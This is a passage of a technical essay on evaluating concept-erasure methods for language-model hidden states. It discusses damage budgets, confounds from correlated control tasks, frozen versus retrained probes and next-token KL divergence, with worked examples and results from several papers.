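An eraser that removes more of the concept will often do more damage, so a fair comparison has to hold either removal or damage fixed. The protocol in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a good example of current practice, does this by capping the loss of control accuracy.

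MANCE is a nonlinear eraser that works in rounds. In each round, it trains a neural network to predict the concept, then moves each vector a small step to make the prediction harder. The step may only follow directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary, which Avitan and colleagues expect to do less damage to other information. A variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes two directions in which the spread of the vectors differs most between the concept's two classes.

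Avitan and colleagues took hidden states from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each, which gives 39 combinations of model and concept:

| Erased concept | Control task |
|---|---|
| Gender | Profession |
| Sycophancy | Answer preference |
| Safety of a response | Helpfulness of the response |

For each combination they drew 12,000 examples and split them 60/20/20, which left 2,400 for testing. They then trained new classifiers for the concept and the control task. If Y_clean and Y_edit are the control accuracies before and after the edit, the damage is

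D_Y = max(0, Y_clean − Y_edit).

The budgets allow a loss of 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. For an eraser that works in rounds, Avitan and colleagues evaluated the vectors after every round. Of the rounds within the budget, they reported the one at which a new neural network came closest to the majority baseline in predicting the erased concept. The table shows how many percentage points above that baseline the network remained, averaged over the combinations that met the budget, with the number of those combinations in brackets.

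| Eraser | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.7 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) | 0.0 (39) |

Another table in the paper puts LEACE at 19.1 and INLP at 15.2 for the tightest budget, but the ranking is the same. The classifier here is a neural network, so the high figures for LEACE and INLP are consistent with their linear guarantees. MANCE++ removes far more of the concept, though its average of 1.6 excludes six of the 39 combinations, which never met the one-point budget.

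Gender is the clearest case of a trade-off. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, when profession accuracy was allowed to drop by at most one point, MANCE++'s best result left the gender classifier 21.5 points above its baseline. When a three-point drop was allowed, the gap fell to 0.8 points.

### Gains, stopping points and small losses

The formula for D_Y counts a gain in control accuracy as zero damage. This is reasonable for a limit on losses, and it prevents a gain on one model from cancelling a loss on another. For instance, after LEACE erased gender, profession accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points across the 13 models. But the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 gained 3.5 and 1.7 points, while the other 11 models lost an average of 0.2 points.

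The rule also discards a warning sign. An unexplained gain of 3.5 points suggests that the new classifier's accuracy depends heavily on chance during training, and that a small loss on another model may also be due to chance. It is better to publish the signed changes alongside D_Y, as Avitan and colleagues do for several erasers.

Avitan and colleagues appear to have chosen the best round under a budget on the same examples that they used to report the result. According to the paper, they used the validation part only to decide when to stop training the classifiers, and they measured both accuracies at every round on the test part. With up to 60 rounds to choose from, some will look good by luck, and picking the best round favours those. LEACE produces only one result, so it gets no such advantage. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 16 points between LEACE and MANCE++, but it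 could decide whether an eraser just meets a budget. The remedy is to choose the round on the validation part and use the test part once, for the final result.

The tightest budget, one point, is close to the limit of what the test can measure, because it is only 24 of the 2,400 test examples. If exactly one of the two control classifiers is right on a share q of the n test examples, the standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly √(q/n). With q = 0.10 and n = 2,400, that is 0.65 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.3 points. A measured loss of 0.8 points is therefore compatible with a true loss of anywhere from zero to two points. On the full *Bias in Bios* test set of 99,335 biographies, the interval with the same q narrows to about ±0.2 points.

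A change of exactly zero should also be checked. After MANCE++ erased safety, helpfulness accuracy changed by 0.0 points on ten of the 13 models. Two classifiers trained on different vectors would seldom match so closely if both were using information in those vectors. The helpfulness classifiers may have given nearly every example the majority label both before and after the edit, in which case damage to the vectors would not have lowered their accuracy. Comparing the original accuracy with the majority baseline would show whether this happened.

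Avitan and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that their damage score covers only the control concepts they listed. A good profession score doesn't show that information about, say, a person's age or nationality has survived.

### When losing accuracy is part of the erasure

A drop in accuracy is most easily misread when the control task is correlated with the erased concept. For example, only 14.6% of the surgeons in the *Bias in Bios* test set are women, so a classifier can use gender as a clue to whether someone is a surgeon. Erasing gender removes that clue, and some lost accuracy may then mean that the erasure is working.

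De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that their classifiers relied on gender. When they removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she", between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. An edit that stopped it from using gender might make it less accurate on men and more accurate on women.

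In some cases a loss is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose the task and the concept each have two equally common labels, and the two labels agree in a share κ of the examples, with κ of at least 0.5. Let a be the task classifier's accuracy on the examples where they agree and b its accuracy on the others. If one treats its output as a guess at the concept, the guess is right with probability

κa + (1 − κ)(1 − b).

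If no linear classifier can beat guessing at the concept, this must equal ½ for any linear task classifier. (If it were below ½, reversing the output would beat guessing.) The task accuracy is then

κa + (1 − κ)b = ½ + (1 − κ)(2b − 1),

which is at most 1.5 − κ. With κ = 0.8, no linear classifier can exceed 70% on the task, however carefully the eraser preserves everything else. This ceiling follows from defining guardedness by accuracy. Erasers that only equalise the class means, such as LEACE, can leave a linear classifier that beats guessing, so the ceiling doesn't strictly apply to them.

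An experiment in the INLP paper shows how strongly a correlation between race and sentiment can affect the result. Ravfogel and colleagues erased race from a network that predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. They varied only the share of happy tweets written in African American English, with the complementary share among the sad tweets.

| Share among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP |
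|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

At a share of 0.5, race gives no clue to sentiment, and erasing it barely lowers accuracy. At 0.8, accuracy before erasure is 0.08 higher, presumably because the network uses race as a shortcut. Losing the shortcut alone should lower accuracy to about 0.76, but erasure lowers it to 0.67. The ceiling doesn't explain the extra drop, because Ravfogel and colleagues fitted each INLP classifier on tweets with a single sentiment. This removes race within each sentiment but still lets sentiment differ between the races. About half of the total loss of 0.17 therefore looks like real damage. The split is approximate because each share had its own network.

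De-Arteaga and colleagues provide a similar benchmark for *Bias in Bios*. When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training, the overall accuracy of their classifiers stayed roughly the same, so explicit signs of gender contributed little to it. This makes it harder to attribute all of the 5.7-point loss on BERT vectors after INLP to the missing gender clue. The comparison is imperfect because subtler clues remained in the text. With equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, new classifiers could still predict gender from the shortened biographies with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy.

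### How correlation misleads the eraser

Correlation can also cause damage by leading the eraser to delete the wrong direction. Erasers such as INLP locate a concept by training a classifier to predict it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can rely on features of the correlated task even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

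The reason lies in the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. Some linear classifiers maximise this distance directly, and others approach the same solution if they train for long enough. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes gender and the second encodes profession, in a group with these four kinds of people:

| Person | Share | Original vector | After one round of INLP |
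|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first coordinate separates men from women perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the people closest to that boundary are the male surgeons and female nurses, whose professions also differ. A classifier that adds the two coordinates uses this difference to reach the largest possible margin, √2 (about 1.41). INLP therefore deletes the direction (1, 1), a mixture of gender and profession.

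After the edit, 80% of the people share the same vector, and a new classifier can predict profession with at most 60% accuracy. Deleting only the first coordinate would have left profession accuracy at 100%. The erasure is also incomplete, because a new classifier can still predict gender with 60% accuracy. A second round would remove the remaining gender information, but only by reducing every vector to zero.

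The proof doesn't cover erasers that use covariances. In this example, LEACE would delete the direction (1.4, 0.6). A new classifier could still predict profession perfectly, and could predict gender with 80% accuracy because profession is correlated with gender.

To see whether real models behave like this, Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on three text datasets and a synthetic one. In one text dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They first trained a classifier only on examples without negation words, so it could not have learned to use them, and erasing negation should not have changed its accuracy. But its accuracy fell to chance whenever task and concept were correlated in the data used to fit INLP. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. They kept the task classifier frozen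 after erasure in these experiments, so a retrained one might have lost less accuracy.

They also warn against stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy begins to drop, a rule close to a damage budget. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing only the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored the concept. The early rounds had mixed the concept and task features. An edit can therefore stay within an accuracy budget and still damage the task features.

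### Testing where task and concept are independent

The remedy is a test set in which the concept gives no information about the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues built a suitable sample for another purpose, predicting gender from the shortened biographies. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the training data and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, for a total of 42,000 biographies. They balanced the validation and test sets the same way. Gender doesn't help predict occupation in such a sample, and the majority baseline falls to 1/21, or 4.8%.

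A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 80% of people have the profession that is typical of their gender.

| Accuracy | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| People in a typical profession | 90% | 74% |
| People in an atypical profession | 50% | 74% |
| Overall, original proportions | 82% | 74% |
| Overall, balanced test set | 70% | 74% |

The retrained classifier scores eight points lower on the original test set and four points higher on the balanced one. The edit has removed a shortcut that made predictions more accurate for most people but less accurate for the rest.

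Balancing only the test set can still hide damage. The original classifier learned the shortcut from unbalanced training data, which lowers its accuracy on the balanced test, so erasure may recover some accuracy there even as it removes real information about professions. Training both classifiers on balanced data avoids this. The eraser should still be fitted on the kind of data it will be used on in practice, since the correlation in that data may be what causes the damage.

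If some combinations are too rare for a balanced sample, one can at least report accuracy for each combination of task and concept. Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier's accuracy on the atypical combinations with that of a classifier trained without access to the correlation. Holstege and colleagues report both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-off group. On *Bias in Bios*, SPLINCE tended to preserve both accuracies better than other erasers when profession and gender were highly correlated.

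Using several control tasks helps for the same reason. In experiments on photographs of faces, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes and measured the damage to the five other attributes most correlated with it, then to the five least correlated. When they erased "male", for example, the most correlated attributes included lipstick and heavy makeup. MANCE++ met the one-point budget for 39 of the 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated ones. Readers would judge the same eraser very differently depending on which of these figures a paper reported.

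### Where the test fits best

The retrained-classifier test is most informative when the edited vectors will be used to train a new classifier. This applies to the hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays and to an employer who plans to train a new screening program on edited vectors. The retrained classifier is then the finished product, so its accuracy on new examples is what the user needs to know.

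The test is largely insensitive to the projection's range and to the loss of dimensions the task doesn't need. That doesn't matter if the deployed system will also use a new classifier trained on the edited vectors, because that classifier will adapt to them as the one in the test did. The control task should be the system's real task, and the test examples should resemble the people the system will serve. For example, an employer who expects a higher share of women among applicants for surgical posts than among surgeons in the web biographies should test on the expected share.

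## What a retrained classifier cannot detect

A classifier retrained on edited vectors can adapt to the edit, so it can still perform well when the same edit damages a language model. The model's later layers receive the edited vectors but keep their old weights.

### Projections with the same kernel

Two projections, P_A and P_B, can delete the same directions but have different ranges. Holstege and colleagues prove that if one linear classifier is trained on the vectors P_A x and another on the vectors P_B x, with the same labels and no regularisation, the two classifiers make the same prediction for every input.

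The proof relies on the fact that one can compute each set of edited vectors from the other. P_A x differs from x only by a vector in the kernel, because applying P_A to the difference gives P_A P_A x − P_A x = 0. P_B has the same kernel, so it also maps this difference to zero, and therefore

P_B(P_A x) = P_B x.

Applying P_B to vectors that P_A has already edited gives the same vectors as applying it to the originals. By the same argument, P_A(P_B x) = P_A x, so P_A turns the P_B-edited vectors back into the P_A-edited ones. An invertible linear map, F, therefore links the two sets of edited vectors.

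A new classifier can absorb F into its weights. If θ are the weights of a classifier for the vectors P_A x, then the weights F⁻ᵀθ give the same scores for the vectors P_B x:

(F⁻ᵀθ)·(P_B x) = θ·(F⁻¹P_B x) = θ·(P_A x).

Any predictions a linear classifier can make from one set of vectors are therefore also possible from the other, with the same training loss. If the loss has a single minimum, training finds matching weights in both cases, and the two classifiers also agree on new inputs.

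The theorem requires this minimum to be unique among weight vectors in the range of the projection. (Any part of the weights perpendicular to the range does not affect the scores.) This condition fails for linear regression if the vectors have more dimensions than there are training examples. It also fails for logistic regression if a linear boundary separates the training labels perfectly, because larger weights then always reduce the loss and no minimum exists. Both can easily happen with hidden states of several thousand dimensions. The two projections still allow the same predictions, but training may settle on different ones.

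In the following example, each vector has two coordinates, a and b. The sign of a is the concept to erase, and the sign of b is the label of the control task. Both projections have the first axis as their kernel. P_A sends (a, b) to (0, b), and P_B sends it to (−2b, b). A frozen classifier with weights (1, 1) predicts a positive label if the sum of the two coordinates is above zero.

| Original vector | Label | Frozen score before | After P_A | Frozen score | After P_B | Frozen score |
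|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | positive | 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | (−4, 2) | −2 |
| (−1, 2) | positive | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | (−4, 2) | −2 |
| (1, −2) | negative | −1 | (0, −2) | −2 | (4, −2) | 2 |
| (−1, −2) | negative | −3 | (0, −2) | −2 | (4, −2) | 2 |

The frozen classifier's score is b after P_A, so it gets every label right, and −b after P_B, so it gets every label wrong. A retrained classifier can get every label right in both cases, for instance with the weights (0, 1), which pick out b.

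P_B is an artificial choice. LEACE would choose P_A here, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated. P_B also moves the vectors much farther, with a mean squared change of 17 compared with 1 for P_A. But the accuracy of a retrained classifier does not reveal these differences.

### Why regularisation doesn't solve the problem

A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence, because F can change the length of the weights. In the example, the shortest weights that recover b after P_A are (0, 1), with a squared length of 1. After P_B they are (−0.4, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.2, because the edited vectors are longer, so smaller weights are enough. A penalty on squared length is therefore five times as large after P_A for the same predictions. A regularised classifier would fit the labels slightly better after P_B, even though that edit ruined the frozen classifier.

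Holstege and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation using the *Bias in Bios* dataset. The control task was to predict whether a biography describes a professor, and they varied how strongly this label was correlated with gender in the training data. At the strongest correlation, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the vectors and the profession label, SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLINCE kept all of it. As the researchers weakened the regularisation penalty, SPLINCE's accuracy advantage over the other two methods became indistinguishable from zero. A classifier with almost no regularisation thus performed about equally well whether the eraser had preserved the covariance or removed nearly all of it.

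They also compared frozen and retrained classifiers directly on all 28 professions. They fine-tuned BERT to predict the profession, erased gender from the vectors entering its last layer, and then either froze that layer or retrained it.

| Eraser | Accuracy, last layer frozen | Accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
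| SPLINCE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

With the last layer frozen, SAL lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the other two methods lowered it by about 0.2. After retraining, the accuracies for all three methods and the unedited vectors were within 0.2 points of one another. Holstege and colleagues suggest that SAL does worse with the frozen layer because it preserves the original vectors less well. The standard errors were 1.0 to 1.2 points after retraining, compared with less than 0.2 with the layer frozen, so small differences after retraining could have gone unnoticed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the retraining used regularisation, but the results fit the pattern the theorem implies.

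Switching to a neural network wouldn't help either. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, which can absorb F just as a linear classifier's weights can. Neural networks rarely have a unique best solution, so their predictions may differ somewhat between P_A and P_B, but the differences would come from training, not from lost information.

The test can still detect damage due to the kernel. If the deleted directions contained information about the control task that the remaining directions lack, retraining the classifier cannot recover that information.

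### Edits that delete nothing

A new classifier can also compensate for any invertible edit. Razdan and Balamurugan write such an edit as

h′ = m + A(h − m),

where h is the original hidden state, m is a fixed centre and A is an invertible matrix. Suppose a linear classifier gave the original vector the score w·h + c. The same score is available from the edited vector:

w·h + c = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′ + c + w·m − (A⁻ᵀw)·m.

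The new classifier uses the weights A⁻ᵀw, and its constant term absorbs everything that does not depend on h′.

If A shrinks one direction to 1% of its length, for example, the new classifier can multiply its weight in that direction by 100. A frozen reader receives only 1% of the signal it relied on, which for many purposes is as bad as losing it. This difference also affects the test of the erased concept, because a retrained classifier may still predict the concept perfectly after the edit shrinks its direction to 1%, even though the model itself now hardly responds to it.

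Razdan and Balamurugan note that regularisation and limited numerical precision can still affect a real classifier. Making a weight 100 times as large makes its squared-weight penalty 10,000 times as large, so even mild regularisation may keep the classifier from recovering the shrunken direction. Whether the test detects the shrinkage then depends on how the tester chose the penalty.

They also point out that they generated no responses after applying LEACE and INLP, so their results for these erasers concern only what a new classifier can predict from the edited vectors. The effect on the models' text remains unknown. The steering experiment, in which many responses changed, used only invertible edits.

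### Losing most of the dimensions

A linear classifier for two labels uses only one direction, that of its weight vector. A classifier for k labels uses at most k − 1, because its predictions depend only on the differences between the labels' scores. An edit could delete all the other directions without changing any predictions. For example, a linear classifier for the 28 professions in *Bias in Bios* uses at most 27 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves at least 741 that an edit could delete.

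An eraser that doesn't take the control task into account will probably remove some of the directions that are useful for it. But many directions may carry overlapping information, in which case a new classifier can use those that remain. Saillenfest and Lemberger provide an example with DIAL, a set of 176,000 tweets labelled as happy or sad and as African American or Standard American English. All the labels are equally common. Each tweet is represented by a 300-dimensional vector from a network that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger used their eraser LEOPARD to remove the information about race, varied the number of dimensions it kept and trained new neural networks to predict both labels.

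| Dimensions kept | Sentiment accuracy | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy, cascaded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (original) | 75.8% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| 200 | 75.2% | 84.8% | 74.8% |
| 150 | 74.9% | 82.8% | 74.7% |
| 75 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| 50 | 71.6% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| 25 | 68.4% | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| 15 | 67.4% | 56.8% | 70.2% |

Cutting the vectors from 300 dimensions to 75 lowered sentiment accuracy by only 2.0 points. With two equally common labels, guessing would be right half the time (the paper lists 33.3%, which doesn't fit), so the retrained classifier kept about 92% of the original's advantage over guessing (23.8 of 25.8 points). Even with 15 dimensions, it kept about two thirds of that advantage. Readers who saw only the 2.0-point drop would have no reason to suspect that three quarters of the dimensions were gone.

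Fine-tuning the network for sentiment probably contributed to this result, since it may have spread sentiment information across many directions. The results were less reassuring on a task with more labels. In the same study, LEOPARD reduced the BERT vectors of *Bias in Bios* from 768 dimensions to 200, also a cut of about three quarters. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.8%, and to 68.1% with the cascaded version. A control task with many labels is therefore likely to be more sensitive to lost dimensions than one with few.

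A component with frozen weights can't learn to use the directions that remain after erasure. Suppose two coordinates each contain a copy of a tweet's sentiment, and a frozen classifier uses only the first. Deleting that coordinate reduces the frozen classifier to guessing, while a retrained one can use the second coordinate and be as accurate as before. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained new classifiers for every setting, so their results don't show how accurate the network's original output layer would have been on the 75-dimensional vectors.

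A new classifier can work with vectors whose length differs from the original. Avitan and colleagues compare MANCE with Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser that Akbari and colleagues introduced in 2025. Obliviator converts each vector into a new set of features and deletes the combinations that best predict the concept. The resulting vector's length depends on how many combinations remain, so it may not match the original. Avitan and colleagues note that one can still train classifiers on these vectors but can't put them back into the model as they are. An eraser can therefore score very well on the retrained-classifier test even if the language model can't process its output.

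### Keeping the classifier frozen

An alternative is to train the classifier on the original vectors and leave it unchanged after the edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use this approach to study edits to BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They call their frozen classifiers "validation probes", where a probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's hidden states. They freeze the probes because they want to know which information an existing model uses, not what a classifier could learn from the edited vectors with more training.

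They define two scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit has changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it has changed another property. Both use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with k possible values, the completeness of an erasure is

C = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(p_after, uniform),

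where p_after contains the probe's probabilities after the edit. C is 1 if the probe gives every value the same probability and 0 if it is certain of one value. Selectivity is

S = 1 − TV(p_after, p_before)/m,

where m is the largest possible change from the original probabilities. It is 1 if the probe's output for the other property stays exactly the same.

Suppose the target property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After the edit, the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. The distance from the uniform distribution is 0.4, so C = 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, which indicates a poor erasure. A probe for the number of a second noun gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.7 afterwards. The distance between these two predictions is 0.1 and m is 0.8, so S = 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 0.88. This probe still predicts "plural", so its accuracy wouldn't reveal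 the change.

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but it has zero completeness if the probe was certain. Canby and colleagues therefore combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) into a third score, reliability, which is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S).

They tested the scores on subject–verb agreement. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the correct verb is "locks", not "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), if that noun was not the subject. The sentences came from Wikipedia, with 40% used to train the validation probes, 40% to fit the edits and 20% (about 305,000 sentences) for testing. Only about one in six test sentences had a non-subject noun just before the blank.

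The grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated in ordinary text. In the test set, the second noun was singular about 86% of the time when the subject was singular and about 71% of the time when it was plural. A probe trained on such data might partly rely on the wrong noun, as Kumar and colleagues warned. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on sentences selected so that the two numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data used to fit the edits, because people who use these methods often can't remove it. On unedited vectors from the last layer, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

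Two of the edits, INLP and R-LACE, erase the subject's number. The other four are counterfactual, meaning they try to turn a singular subject into a plural one or the reverse. For these, completeness measures how close the probe comes to being certain of the new value. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make limited changes to a vector so that a neural network predicts the new value. The table shows the last-layer results at the setting that gave each method its highest reliability.

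| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The selectivity column measures damage. INLP deleted only eight directions, but the probe's output for the second noun moved by an average of 22% of the largest possible change. The correlation between the two nouns may explain part of this. A control that erases eight random directions would show how much comes from deleting any eight directions.

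The ranking of the methods depends on the layer. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and R-LACE came last in nearly all layers. An edit that does well in the last layer may therefore do poorly in the middle of the model.

Canby and colleagues also fed the edited last-layer vectors into BERT's own output layer. Before the edits, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of sentences. AlterRep reduced this share to almost zero at most settings, as expected from an edit that reverses the subject's number. Across the methods, edits with higher reliability usually had a larger effect on BERT's answers, which suggests that the probes measure something BERT uses. But the relationship was least clear for INLP and R-LACE, the two erasure methods.

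For the same task and type of classifier, keeping the classifier frozen makes the test stricter. If a frozen classifier does as well after the edit as before, a retrained one should too, because it could use the same weights. Only a failure of training, such as overfitting, could prevent this. But a retrained classifier can succeed where the frozen one fails, which means the information is still in the vectors, in a form the old classifier can't use. Running both versions is therefore worthwhile.

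### When frozen probes mislead

A frozen probe can give the wrong answer for vectors unlike those it was trained on. Canby and colleagues suspect that this explains INLP's low completeness of 0.33. AlterRep reached 1.00 with the same classifiers. Its counterfactual edits imitate real sentences, since "boy" could have been "boys". INLP instead produces erased vectors, which match no English sentence because their subject is neither singular nor plural. The probe was not trained on erased vectors, so its output may reveal little about what they contain.

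For example, suppose a coordinate is 4 for singular subjects and 0 for plural ones, and the probe subtracts 2 from it to get the log-odds of "singular". An eraser sets the coordinate to 0 in every vector. This removes all information about number, but the probe now assigns "plural" a probability of 0.88 every time, so completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.38, or 0.24. If the eraser had set the coordinate to 2, halfway between the two values, the probe would have given 0.50 and completeness would have been 1. A retrained classifier avoids this mistake by adjusting its constant term.

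LEACE reduces this risk because its fixed vector b keeps the average of the vectors the same. Canby and colleagues applied INLP as a projection without such a correction, so this kind of error may have lowered INLP's score. The uniform target is also hard to meet. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular, and a probe that predicted this frequency when it had no other information would score only 0.60.

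The same problem can distort selectivity. If an edit moves the vectors into an unfamiliar region, a probe's output for the second noun may change even though the information about that noun is intact and the model still uses it correctly. Applying the frozen probe to vectors from a random-erasure control helps to check for this. If its output changes just as much there, the result is weak evidence about the particular directions the eraser removed.

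The size of the apparent damage also depends on the probe. The results in the table come from probes that are small neural networks. When Canby and colleagues used linear probes instead, INLP and R-LACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity. They attribute this to nonlinear information, which a linear edit may leave in place and a neural network can still use. The methods kept the same order of reliability in each layer with both kinds of probe.

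Like a retrained classifier, a frozen probe covers only properties for which someone has labels. It may also use different directions from the model, even for the property it was trained to predict. Suppose two coordinates contain identical copies of a noun's number, and the probe weights them equally while the model's next layer uses only the first. Deleting either copy halves the probe's score but leaves its sign correct, so the probe remains as accurate as before. Deleting the second copy has no effect on the model, but after the first is deleted, the model can no longer use the noun's number.

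## Why passing both tests says little about next-token probabilities

A language model's unembedding matrix is a fixed matrix that converts a hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Neither the word-similarity test nor the retrained-classifier test applies this matrix to the edited hidden states. How much damage they can miss depends on which edits change the next-token distribution, and by how much.

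### Which logit changes matter

Suppose an edit adds D_i to the logit of token i. If the token's original probability is p_i, its new probability is

p′_i = p_i e^(D_i) / Σ_j p_j e^(D_j).

The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average of ln(p_i/p′_i), weighted by the original probabilities. Substituting the formula for p′_i gives

KL = ln(Σ_i p_i e^(D_i)) − Σ_i p_i D_i.

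For small changes, this is about half the variance of D under the original probabilities:

KL ≈ ½ [Σ_i p_i D_i² − (Σ_i p_i D_i)²].

*Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction* (2025) expresses the exact KL divergence between two softmax distributions as an infinite series that starts with this variance term. The later terms matter more as the changes grow.

Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the variance, so raising all logits equally has no effect on it, however large the increase. The following table shows this for three tokens with original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

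| Logit changes D | New probabilities | KL, exact | KL, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50, 0.39, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0.29, 0.60, 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the weighted average of D is −0.5 and that of D² is 0.9, so the variance is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and half of that is about 0.33. The change (1, 1, 1) is the longest of the three vectors, but it's the only one that has no effect on the probabilities.

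The approximation fails badly when an edit strongly raises a token that had almost no probability. If a token with a probability of 0.001 gains 10 logits and the others stay the same, the approximation (half the variance) gives only 0.05 nats, but the exact KL divergence is 3.13 nats because the token's probability jumps to 0.96. If the token lost 10 logits instead, the KL divergence would be only 0.009 nats, since the token had so little probability to lose. Erasure can raise a token's logit by deleting a part of the hidden state that points away from the token's unembedding row, because that part was keeping the logit low.

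An edit that shifts the last hidden state by δ, after the final rescaling, adds w_i·δ to the logit of token i, where w_i is the token's unembedding row. The variance of these additions, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, is δᵀHδ, where H is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the same weights. *FishBack* (2026) uses H to describe how the output responds to a change in the final hidden state. For such an edit, H is the matrix F in Bell's formula. The output changes a lot only if the edit adds different amounts to the logits of tokens that have, or gain, substantial probability.

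Because H depends on the probabilities, the same edit can do very different amounts of damage in different contexts. Suppose an edit lowers the logit of "she" by 1 and leaves all others unchanged. Where "she" had a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.12 nats. Where it had a probability of 0.001, the divergence is about 0.0004 nats, roughly 300 times smaller. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two hidden states that are close together may produce very different token distributions, and two that are far apart may produce similar ones.

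Changing a model's hidden state can shift the odds between some words a lot and between others hardly at all. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed this with Llama 2 7B in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They chose contexts where "king" was a natural next word, such as "Long live the", and added a vector to the hidden state that was meant to turn male words into female ones. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely next word at twice the smallest strength they tried, and "king" was no longer in the top five at the largest. Someone who compared only "King" and "king" would have missed nearly all of this change.

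### A small change in angle, a large change in logits

In the earlier example of dilution, each of the two vectors, scaled to length 1, had a component of 0.1 in the deleted direction. Deleting that direction lowered the cosine between them only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.495.

Logits depend on the length of the hidden state, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. If a hidden state has length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 with the deleted direction, its component in that direction is 0.1 × 50 = 5. For a token whose unembedding row has length 1 and points in the same direction, the deletion lowers the logit by 5, which divides the token's odds against any unaffected token by e⁵, or about 148. If the token had a probability of 0.5 and no other logit changed, its probability falls to 0.007, and the KL divergence is 1.81 nats.

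A length of 50 is not extreme. If the final rescaling gives the coordinates a mean square of 1, a vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of 64 before any learned weights are applied. Perfect alignment is less realistic, because few unembedding rows will point exactly along a deleted direction. But the deleted directions aren't random. When the concept is gender, the deleted direction may well line up with the difference between the rows for "he" and "she", since the model uses that difference to set their relative probabilities.

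One could apply the word-similarity test to the unembedding rows instead of the hidden states. The affected token's row would then shrink to zero, and its cosine with any other row would be undefined. This would be easy to spot if the token were in one of the rated pairs, but SimLex-999 has no pronouns, so the loss would go unnoticed if the token were "he" or "she".

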